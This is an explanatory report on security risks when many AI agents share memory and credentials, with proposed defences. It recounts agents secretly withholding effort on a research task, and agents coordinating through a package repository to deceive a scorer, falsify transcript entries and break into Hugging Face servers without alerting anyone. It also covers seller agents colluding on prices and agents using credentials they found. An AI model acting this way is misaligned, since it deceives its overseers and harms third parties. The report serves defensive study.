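According to the post, the agents shared a notebook and sent their datasets to an automatic scoring system. One agent reasoned that the task amounted to finding ways around safety monitoring. It accepted that this was legitimate research, but decided to stop looking for new methods and refine existing ones, and wrote this decision in the notebook. Later agents did the same. The scores still looked normal, and Anthropic found out three days later, when someone wondered why progress was slow and read the notebook.

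The shared notebook may not explain all of this. The agents were all Claude models, so some might have made the same decision without reading about it there. Giving half of them separate notebooks would have shown how much the shared one contributed.

Whether the refusal itself was a fault is also debatable. thezvi argues that Anthropic had asked for something that could easily be misused, and that one might not want a model to go along with it. On this view, the problem was that the agents withheld effort without telling anyone, which thezvi attributes to the process and perhaps a lack of trust, and the agents needed a way to refuse openly. An owner still faces a practical problem similar to an injection, because the agents' results looked normal while a note in a shared file was changing what they did.

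### Warnings, labels and separate notes

The best-tested defence, a brief warning about self-spreading ideas in the agents' instructions, is also the easiest to add. When Papadopoulos and colleagues tried it, the agents became almost immune. Even a much weaker warning could be enough. In the example with five readers, reducing the probability of compliance from 30% to 15% lowers R from 1.5 to 0.75, so an outbreak would reach four agents on average and then die out. However, the researchers caution that larger and more capable groups may strain such protections more, because persuasive messages will have more chances to develop.

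Marking where text came from is more general. Labels like those that keep private data from leaving could also identify outside text, including the forum page and any part of it that an agent copies into the notes. But a label that only the model sees is just more text, and Shapira and colleagues argue that models can't reliably tell instructions from data. The label is more useful if the harness acts on it, for example by refusing to save anything to common memory after an agent has read an outside page. That rule would also prevent the login agent from recording a legitimate solution it found on the forum. SEAgent's rules on tool calls work in a similar way to this kind of harness enforcement.

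Making the project instructions read-only blocks the most dangerous way for a compromised agent to affect the others. The protection has to be set from outside the developer's account, or the agents could remove it. The file also shouldn't tell agents to follow a web document that others can edit, because anyone who edits that document could change the rules the agents follow. The owner would have to approve changes to the instructions, which takes little time if they change once a week but could become a nuisance if agents propose changes every hour.

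Giving each agent its own memory stops a poisoned note from reaching the others directly, but it also stops useful notes. A middle option is to give each agent private notes and let a person or a simple program move selected facts, such as the current version of the database library, into a common file. Separate memory lowers *n* but not to zero, because messages and project files would still connect the agents, just as Discord connected Doug and Mira, who had separate memories.

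Regular resets limit how often agents read a poisoned note. In the example with a 5% chance per session, restoring the shared notes after 5 sessions instead of 20 would lower the chance that an agent obeys the note at least once from 64% to 23%. The owner has to restore a version known to be clean and restart the agents at the same time, because a poisoned backup or a session that is still running may otherwise bring the instruction back.

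## When do agents meant to be separate begin to cooperate?

Agents can start passing text to each other even when their owner never connected them and no attacker is involved. In the Hugging Face case of July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a package repository they shared, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents that looked for help usually had an impossible task, a lot of time, and a place to write where others could read. It is less clear whether cooperating made them more capable.

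The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members carried out the investigation with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. On the same day, 26 August, OpenAI published its own technical report, which also covers the months before the attack.

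### Notes in a package repository

OpenAI's sandboxes had limited internet access or none. Agents requested code libraries from Artifactory, a package repository that fetches libraries from outside and keeps copies. Many agents shared one Artifactory credential, which let them write files there as well as read them.

According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run on 8 May had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files it couldn't reach. It tried to get to the internet through Artifactory, failed, and happened to leave a file behind. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a protein database reasoned that some other agent might have it, and left a note in Artifactory asking for the file. By the next day, other agents had found notes of this kind and were adding their own. The shared credential let the agents do all of this without exploiting a flaw. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in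 Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by drawing on information from the notes.

Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) differs from OpenAI's report on how the agents began to cooperate. Summarizing a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, Fortune says that researchers gave a model tasks that should have been impossible, and that the model launched several copies of itself, which left each other messages. OpenAI's report says that nobody intended the tasks to be impossible, and it describes agents in separate runs that came across each other's notes. The difference matters because copies launched by one model would have reason to expect other agents, while the agents in OpenAI's version had to infer that others existed. OpenAI's report is probably more reliable because it gives dates and details for each step, although OpenAI is describing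 its own mistake.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this early. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A day later, an alert led on-call staff to the board, and they advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage.

Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then cleared the board and fixed the flaw by 6 July. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for security incidents still didn't recognise the significance of the messages, and METR attributes the clearing to a switch to a fresh copy of Artifactory. That copy still let agents write where others could read, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

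### From a request for help to an attack

The test was ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit the flaw to retrieve a piece of data called the flag. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

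Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same Artifactory and that it could create folders there, so it put a request for help in a folder's name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 apparently didn't realise that it had started the messaging, and reasoned that many agents had discovered it at the same moment.

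Within hours, the agents had also worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their records to see how they had obtained the flag. Trying to deceive this scorer became their largest project over the next four days. METR believes that OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

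The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scorer. On the morning of 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose data. Another agent reproduced the method, and the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, they eventually ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

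At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later, without knowing whose agents had carried it out.

OpenAI found the connection only on 20 July, while it was investigating an attack by agents on its own systems. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. In the later attack on OpenAI's systems, agents running on a different model had used key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. The two groups didn't have to be running at the same time, because the key material was still there.

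### Why impossible tasks mattered

The makers of ExploitGym estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the flaw that the task specifies. OpenAI used a stricter measure and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

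times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Some of that difference may be due to running time. An agent stops when it solves its task, but one with an impossible task keeps exploring until its token budget runs out. OpenAI also found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the board. The two causes work together, since an impossible task keeps a persistent agent running. These tasks also led agents to Artifactory, because an agent that can't break into a program will often look for another version of it, and the package repository was the obvious place to look.

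Only a small minority of the agents joined the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 participants were 6% of them. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Those that found it may have been unusually easy to persuade, so we can't infer from the 90% who joined the attack what an average agent would have done.

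Training probably contributed as well. OpenAI believes that habits from sub-agent training carried over to settings without the official messaging tool. In one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI also says the agents that built the July board came from a model it had trained while the earlier board existed. They may have rediscovered the idea quickly because training had already rewarded something similar.

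The agents' instructions seem to have mattered too. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its agents the harness and standing instructions of its commercial coding product. Their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of what it had been with the short, generic instructions used in research. But OpenAI doesn't report whether the agents also stopped using each other's notes.

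### How the group divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same task as the founder. It had a much larger budget, so the founder gave it a file of notes and handed its own research over to it. The second agent also called itself PHASEONE, with a different ending, and became the most prominent organiser. It looked for ways to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter the agents' records, and interfere with the grading.

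The organiser sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, and many of those agents passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work from it, directly or indirectly. However, it sent only about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active, so the agents divided up most of the work without it. When the attack began, other agents took over as coordinators and assigned newcomers to what they called "lanes".

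The agents also developed rules for things they shared. One agent could "own" a file, and others could call for a hold or veto a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. A teammate had a backup but was reluctant to break the rule that only the owner could write to it. It announced a countdown, waited for objections, then restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate.

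These rules often failed. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Another called for a hold, then discovered that someone had overwritten a repository anyway (a lost update). After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign messages cryptographically. However, only 429 of the more than 70,000 messages and files had a signature, and at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

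Some of this order may have come from the agents' similarity. They often understood very short messages that a person would find hard to interpret, and METR suggests that copies of the same model with similar tasks already share much of the context. Two agents also independently invented personal mailboxes, about five hours apart. The first mailbox went unused, but other agents copied the second.

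### Agents that risked their own tasks

The group had some questions that an agent could answer only by risking failure at its own task. One was whether a target program would come back in an easier form after a crash, but an agent that tested this would probably lose its target for good. Another was what happened during scoring, which starts only after an agent has submitted its answer and stopped. A few agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after their own runs had ended, although a mistake could have made their submissions fail.

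The organiser appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left. One agent agreed to crash its target, then tried to delay by two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent's reasoning suggests that it went ahead, but the investigators couldn't confirm this. Another volunteer tried to force its container to restart and never reported back. Within ten minutes, the others were warning each other not to repeat the experiment.

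Many of the agents that volunteered for this apparent self-sacrifice believed they had already failed, because their records showed that they had seen the calculated flag. One with a very large remaining budget wrote that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero" before it agreed. The agents' reasoning also mentions altruism, but an agent with more to lose might decide differently. The agent that first proposed the experiments on the scoring removed its own a few minutes before it submitted, because it judged the risk to its task too high for the likely benefit.

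The agents' reasons for joining the attack also suggest that their own tasks mattered more than loyalty to the group. The investigators had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every motive it found.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
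| Infrastructure or credentials for common use | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting a target program | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The model classified about 60% of the agents as joining mainly to understand the scorer and about 30% as joining mainly for solutions or records, though the investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. METR therefore concludes that the attack was primarily an attempt to understand the scorer. OpenAI reports that the agents were trying to find solutions, and Anderson, who wrote before METR's findings were public, also describes answers as the goal. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because most agents had both motives and the records of earlier attempts could serve either purpose.

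### Refusals and falsified records

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One identified the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided to avoid them. Another had a key that could delete or restart some of Hugging Face's machines. It chose not to do either, but kept exploring with stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had found. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed this as a form of deception, and the third agent complied.

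Such cases were rare. One agent that continued despite its doubts gave the reasons "task impossible, peers doing it". This reasoning worries Anderson most, because each agent that joins gives the next one another reason to join. However, the investigators couldn't rerun the research model with and without the board, so nobody has measured how much other agents' example influenced them.

No agent alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it, although they didn't look for one. Some agents reported problems to the board instead, as if it were in charge. An owner could at least remove the second obstacle by giving every agent a simple way to reach a person.

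Agents also falsified some of their own records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contain an entry that doesn't match what the agent did. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents said they were trying to deceive the scorer, and there was little sign that they wanted to deceive people. More careful falsification would be harder to spot, so the true number may be higher.

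The two reports don't agree on how far this went. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR says the false entries appear in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. OpenAI may mean a different set of logs, but neither report explains the discrepancy, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on an agent's records after an incident.

### How much the investigators could check

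The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two visits they had up to 285 transcripts, which covered only about 30% of the messages about the attack. After they noted this in their draft, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 more transcripts. To test the larger set, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and nearly all the rest to a particular agent. Gaps in the evidence are therefore unlikely to have changed the overall picture of that week.

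Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to rely on AI for most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they noticed only later, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For instance, it failed to make clear that one agent had deliberately given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description. The investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them on purpose, though they saw no sign of it. The counts of messages and agents are probably more reliable than the accounts of what happened, which depend on what the model selected and how it summarised it.

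The inquiry's terms are also open to criticism. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. METR gives the official period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all its transcripts date from 7 July or later. Both periods exclude the notes in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The inquiry also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI supplied all the data, could remove anything that wasn't already public, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty.

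METR replies that, apart from the removals it marks, OpenAI took out nothing important to the conclusions. It accepted no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about wording and removals, but it stands by its claims. This is unusually frank, and the report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI. But the inquiry can't show how common such behaviour is, because it examined only one incident, which OpenAI chose.

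### Sellers that were supposed to compete

Agents can also start cooperating when their tasks are possible. Anthropic had three to eight agents play sellers, each with the same wholesale price and the goal of maximising its own profit. In this kind of market, economists expect sellers to undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

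When Anthropic removed every direct communication channel, the agents still used the public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but equal prices alone don't prove it, because competition would also bring identical sellers to a single price. A price that stayed well above cost would point to collusion, but Anthropic's description doesn't give the price level. The agreement on minimum prices is much clearer evidence of collusion.

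In both this game and the Hugging Face case, agents with separate tasks had something to gain from working together and a way to arrange it. But being able to communicate doesn't guarantee cooperation. Anthropic also had agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Although these agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

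### Does cooperation make agents more capable?

The Hugging Face case suggests that agents can achieve more by cooperating than one could alone. METR lists several results that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved even with a very long run, including a way to see part of the command that started the scoring. That result is particularly convincing because an agent that has already stopped can't learn anything from its own scoring, so another agent has to receive the information. The board also spread discoveries quickly, so hundreds of agents could use an attack that one had found.

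METR is careful about how much this proves. The agents never found a general way to deceive the scorer during the period investigated, and some of their coordination may have distracted them from that goal. There was also no control group of agents with the same budgets but no board. With over a thousand agents working for days, a few would probably have made important discoveries alone.

Anthropic compared cooperating and independent agents more directly by having both search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. It gave 45 cooperating agents identical instructions, a shared forum and their own virtual machines. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. The independent agents searched assigned parts of the projects' core code. The figures below are for the model Mythos Preview.

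| | Independent agents | 45 agents with a forum |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| Flaws in core code per million tokens | 3.2 | About 4.9 |

The group found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so after 6.5 million tokens it would have had about 64, around three times the independent agents' 21. But about half of the group's finds lay outside the core code, where the independent agents had no instructions to look. Counting only flaws in the core code, the group would have had about 32. A gap of this size between two runs could easily be chance, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this measure.

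The comparison isn't quite fair to the group either, because the last row counts all the group's tokens, including those used outside the core code. A better test would let independent agents search wherever they liked, without a forum. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the group's success came from exchanging information and how much from being free to choose easy places to search.

The two methods also found different sets of flaws, with only 12 in common. The group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, even though it used four times as many tokens. Agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that groups like this will eventually outperform uncoordinated searches. For now, someone who wants to find as many flaws as possible should probably use both methods.

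Anderson sees no contradiction between the experiment and the Hugging Face case. An independent agent can find a flaw confined to one piece of code, so a group has little advantage there. An attack on a company usually requires exploiting several flaws in a row, and one agent's discovery may be exactly what another needs. A group can also do more before the defenders react. This explanation is plausible and fits how the agents built on each other's work at Hugging Face, but nobody has yet compared groups and single agents on a whole attack with equal budgets.

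Anderson also expects groups that form this way to have more ambitious goals than the average agent, because an agent with a harder goal has more reason to seek help. The agents with impossible tasks fit that pattern, but their goal was only to pass a test. Anderson accepts that the incident is mixed evidence for the idea.

For some kinds of work, a group does much worse than one agent. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were spread among them. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using other models only 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups tended to settle on what everyone already believed instead of pooling what they knew.

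The agents on OpenAI's message board had a similar weakness. They passed a false belief about the scorer on to newcomers, so more and more agents worked on a problem that didn't exist. An agent that had submitted the calculated flag and passed could have corrected them, but by then it would have stopped running.

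## What goes wrong when agents share a credential, and how can each have its own?

In the Hugging Face case, one credential for a package repository let agents in separate sandboxes leave notes for each other. Even when agents that share a credential never communicate, the owner can't tell afterwards which one acted, and can't shut one out without stopping the rest. Giving each agent its own narrow, short-lived credential solves much of this, but it doesn't stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs for its work.

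### Ten agents on one token

Suppose the online shop now runs ten agents that share one access token for its cloud account. An access token is a string of characters that a program sends with each request as its credential. It is unrelated to the tokens that providers use to measure text. At 02:14, one of the agents deletes 300 customer records.

The cloud provider's log records the deletion, the time and the token, but all ten agents share that token, so the log doesn't identify which one made the deletion. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that if the token belongs to the developer, the deletion will look like the developer's own in every later log.

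The developer can still search the agents' transcripts. None of the 44 incidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* involved an agent effectively erasing evidence from its transcript or other logs. But METR can't rule out worse incidents that nobody noticed. In the Hugging Face case, about 7% of the transcripts contained a false entry.

The token also has to permit whatever any of the ten agents needs. Suppose each agent needs four permissions, two common to all ten and two unique to it. The token then carries 2 + 10 × 2 = 22 permissions, 18 more than any one agent needs, and an attacker who takes over the newsletter agent gets all 22.

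If the developer responds to the deletion by withdrawing the token, all ten agents stop, possibly halfway through a release. The developer then has to give a new token to every agent except the one that deleted the records, but can't tell from the log which one that was. With customers waiting, the developer may well leave the old token in place.

### Agents that keep running after a stop

The developer could stop the agents' processes instead, but a stop command may miss some of them. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in October 2026. They ran all three with the same model in fresh containers and judged the results by the state of the container, not by the agents' reports.

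Claude Code's stop command reported success and removed the background task from its list, but the process kept running. Gemini CLI had no stop command, and the process ID it listed for a task belonged to a surrounding shell instead of the task's own process. Codex CLI stopped the right process. Each result held in all five runs.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found similar gaps in six open-source frameworks for building agents, using small scripts in place of a model. Each framework had at least one set-up in which the program reported a run as cancelled, but the run's action still took effect afterwards. The outcome depended on details few users would notice. In three frameworks, the same tool stopped properly when run in the main thread but not in a separate one.

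Five of the frameworks can pause an action until a person approves it, but in all five, another action from the same step went ahead during the pause. If that other action is a payment, a refusal comes too late to stop it. When Khan generated 1,000 random workflows for one framework, all 577 actions that shared a step with a paused action took effect during the pause.

Khan proposes routing every action through a separate program. In tests, the program blocked all the violations and added about a millisecond per write, but it can't stop an action that reaches the service by another route.

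Withdrawing a credential makes the service refuse the orphaned agent's next request wherever the process is running, although it doesn't undo earlier ones. If the agents share a token, withdrawing it also stops the other nine. People can miss a process when they shut agents down. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a contained experiment in which researchers overlooked one agent process during a shutdown, and it became active again with the credentials it had kept.

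### Who can read a credential on the machine

Separate credentials don't help much on the developer's laptop, because the agents there can normally read each other's credentials. Li and colleagues confirmed this in *Ring-0 by Default* for secret keys in environment variables under all three harnesses.

They then asked the agents to read such a secret. Codex CLI's agent printed it in five of five runs and Claude Code's in four of five, while Gemini CLI's agent masked it every time. No harness enforced the masking. Since the model was the same, the difference probably comes from each harness's instructions and tools. But with so few runs, five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

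In all 45 of the audit's runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could. With permission prompts switched off, Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite their own transcripts, so a developer who wants reliable evidence of what happened needs a log the agents can't edit.

These results apply to particular versions of the three products, which ran without a person at the keyboard. Whether environment variables can be read depends on the operating system rather than the product, so a new version of a harness is unlikely to change this unless it separates the processes.

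### What companies report

Password-manager company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies in late May and early June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 71% of respondents said their agents could reach sensitive information. At about four in ten organisations, agents could reach data that nobody had approved for them. Forty percent of developers gave agents persistent access, which 1Password defines as access that nobody revokes when the task ends.

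A third of the developers who use agents reported that their company had a breach or security incident connected with non-human accounts that had too many permissions. Non-human accounts also include those used by ordinary automated programs, so agents may have caused only some of these incidents. One network administrator described an outage in which an agent was using an expired credential. Finding the cause took a long time because the company kept almost no records of what its non-human accounts did.

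1Password is building a product that issues credentials to individual agents, so it profits if companies worry about this. The answers are also the respondents' own estimates, and people may disagree about when access is too broad. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives, found that fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were and what those agents could access. Okta sells identity software, so it has a similar commercial interest. The 40% for persistent access seems the most trustworthy of these figures, because developers were reporting what they do themselves.

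### Agents that use credentials they find

Leaving credentials within an agent's reach is risky because agents sometimes use ones meant for someone else. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), researchers planted an administrator's credential in databases where agents had limited permissions. Over 4,032 trials, agents came across the credential in 106 and used it in 24 of those, or 23%.

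Eighteen of the 24 uses came from one task, which required a change to the database's structure that the agent's own permissions didn't allow. When the database rejected the change, the agent searched the tables, found the credential and made the change as administrator. Two small models accounted for all 24 uses, so larger models might behave differently. In another task, no agent used the credential in 288 trials, but none of them ever saw it, so we can't tell from that result whether they would have chosen not to use it.

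Larger models have done this too. According to *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), Google's Gemini twice entered real protected systems with credentials it had found in public code repositories, and stopped only after gaining access.

An agent can also expose credentials while following instructions. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant whose project instructions directed it to an access token in a settings file that also held production passwords and a credential for the personnel system. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. The report comes from NordLayer, a security vendor, but the mistake is plausible. Keeping the token in its own file would have prevented most of the exposure.

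Stored memory can mix up credentials in a similar way. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) simulated a set of apps with 99 users and put every user's logins into one shared memory. For 85% of the apps a task required, the agent received at least one login that belonged to someone else, but it rarely used one. In the main tests, DeepSeek's model used another user's login in either none or three of 60 runs, depending on how the notes were worded.

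The researchers then removed the user's own login for one app and presented another person's login as if it were the user's. Each of the seven models now used that login in 80–94% of runs. In one run, the agent bought earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed all nine automatic checks, because the checks tested only whether the purchase had happened.

Naming the owner next to each login reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. With the names added, each model completed three to five fewer tasks when the memory contained only correct logins. Much of the misuse returned when the notes named the wrong owner. The measure takes little effort and is well worth taking, but it still depends on the model taking the name into account. The paper by So and colleagues recommends it as a second layer behind access control.

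### A separate identity and a short-lived token

With separate identities, each agent has its own account or key at every service it uses. *Agyn* (2026), an open-source platform for running agents, gives each agent its own certificate at startup and sends that identity with each request. The log for 02:14 would then show which agent deleted the records. The newsletter agent could have done so only if deletion was among its four permissions. The developer could also revoke the responsible agent's access while the other nine kept working.

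Some agents also need to carry a person's identity. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker of KloudStax distinguishes between a job for the business and a task for one person. An agent that sorts every customer's support tickets acts under its own identity alone, but one that changes servers for an engineer should also carry the engineer's identity. It may then do only what both it and the engineer are permitted to do.

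Even with its own identity, an agent can leak its token. If a token lasts 90 days and leaks at a random moment, a thief can use it for another 45 days on average unless somebody notices. With a 15-minute token, the average is 7.5 minutes. This protection disappears if the agent also holds a refresh token, because a thief can take that too and exchange it for new access tokens. Short lifetimes also make renewal failures more likely, such as the outage in 1Password's survey.

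A token can also stay valid after the work that required it is finished. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a monitor called PORTICO that grants a permission for one part of a task and withdraws it when that part is done. The release agent could then reach the package registry only while publishing, even though its session continues afterwards.

### Token exchange and attenuation

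The usual way to combine a person's permissions with an agent's is token exchange, part of OAuth, a common standard for letting one program act at a service on somebody's behalf. The agent sends the person's token and its own to an authorisation server, the program that issues tokens. It gets back a new token that names the person as the one it acts for and the agent as the one who acts. If *U* is the set of things the user may do and *A* the set of things the agent may do, the new token should allow at most

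*U* ∩ *A*,

which is whatever appears in both sets.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that the token exchange standard can record a whole chain of agents, but doesn't guarantee that the infrastructure will narrow permissions at every step. The owner has to configure the server to narrow them.

Narrowing a permission when passing it on is called attenuation. An orchestrator can ask the authorisation server for a narrower token each time it passes work to a sub-agent, but then every step depends on the server. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes two token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, that let the holder add restrictions to a token without contacting the issuer. With these, an orchestrator can quickly start dozens of sub-agents, each with a token limited to its own part of the work.

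The service at the end has to check the whole chain. In *AgentCap* (2026), every agent signs the token that it passes on. The checking program starts with the last token and works back to the first:

1. It checks the signature on the sub-agent's token.
2. It checks that this token allows no more than the token it came from.
3. It checks that nobody has revoked the token.
4. It repeats these checks for each earlier token, and finally verifies the signature of the original issuer.

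A chain fails if any part of it is invalid, so revoking the orchestrator's token also blocks its sub-agents, including an orphan whose process the developer can't find.

*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) proposes tokens that contain no permissions. A sub-agent proves who it is and who delegated the task to it, and the service works out the sub-agent's current permissions at each request. Revocation then takes effect at the next request, as long as the service looks up the latest permissions every time. The drawback is that every request needs this lookup, because the service can't decide from the token alone.

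Many tools don't support any of this yet. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools. Of those servers, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

### Tokens tied to one machine or process

An ordinary token works for anyone who has a copy. According to Ganesan, malicious versions of the software package Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines in 2025. A thief could use many such credentials from anywhere.

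A service can prevent this by tying the token to a private key that the agent's machine creates. The service then accepts the token only with a fresh signature made with that key. A thief who copies only the token can't use it, but if the private key is stored in an ordinary file, the thief may copy both.

Ganesan proposes keeping agents' keys in a security chip that signs requests without releasing the keys. Each agent gets a different key for each service, and a person signs a statement of what the agent may do and until when. When the agent asks for a signature, a separate program supplies the service's address from the actual network connection, so injected text can't redirect the signature to an attacker's site.

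On a shared laptop, another agent might still ask the chip to sign on its behalf. In Ganesan's design, the program that controls the chip therefore runs outside the agents' account and signs only for processes it started. It also records every request it signs or refuses, and a person has to approve high-risk actions. Ganesan concedes that the check on processes is weaker on systems that can't reliably determine which program started which.

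### A proxy that holds the credential

With a credential proxy, the agent never has the credential. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes the proxy used in its sandboxes for agents. The agent sends a request that contains a placeholder instead of a key. A proxy outside the sandbox intercepts the request, checks whether it goes to a service that the owner has listed, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. If injected text causes the agent to print its credentials, it can print only the placeholder.

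The proxy can also fetch the key from a password manager when needed, so Docker's store contains only a reference to it. For services that accept only a fixed key, Thakker considers a proxy the only way to keep that key out of the agent.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare company's version, which gives each agent its own proxy. The proxy also limits how often the agent may send requests, where it may send them and how large they may be. An earlier audit had found the company's secrets scattered across start-up scripts, settings files that any account could read, and project folders. According to VentureBeat, credentials still pass through the agent itself in most deployments.

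### One refund through the whole chain

Suppose a support worker at the shop asks the orchestrator to handle a complaint about order 5120. The customer should get €40 back, so the orchestrator assigns the refund to a payment sub-agent. The payment provider accepts only the shop's fixed key, which a proxy holds.

| Step | What the holder may do |
|---|---|
| Support worker | Read orders, change delivery addresses, refund up to €200 |
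| Orchestrator's own identity | Read orders, read supplier contracts, refund up to €100 |
| Orchestrator's token after the exchange | Read orders, refund up to €100 |
| Payment sub-agent's token | Read order 5120 and refund it once, up to €40, within five minutes |
| Request that leaves the proxy | Refund €40 for order 5120 |

The exchange removes permission to change addresses, which the orchestrator lacks, and permission to read supplier contracts, which the support worker lacks. The orchestrator then narrows the token to one order and one amount. It also ties the token to the payment sub-agent's key, so another agent that copies the token can't use it.

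The proxy checks the chain, compares the request with the last token and only then adds the shop's key. It records the refund under the names of the payment sub-agent, the orchestrator and the support worker. The payment provider's log shows only the shop, so the proxy's log is needed to trace the refund to those three.

If the complaint contains hidden text asking for €90 on order 7777, the proxy refuses the request even if both agents follow the text, because the limit is now in the token as well as in the orchestrator's instructions. But if the hidden text falsely says the goods arrived broken, and the agents try to pay out the €40 for order 5120, the request passes every check.

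### Proof of continuity

Tying a token to a key provides proof of possession, meaning evidence that whoever sends a request holds the token. *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) argues that this proof isn't enough when an agent holds several tokens.

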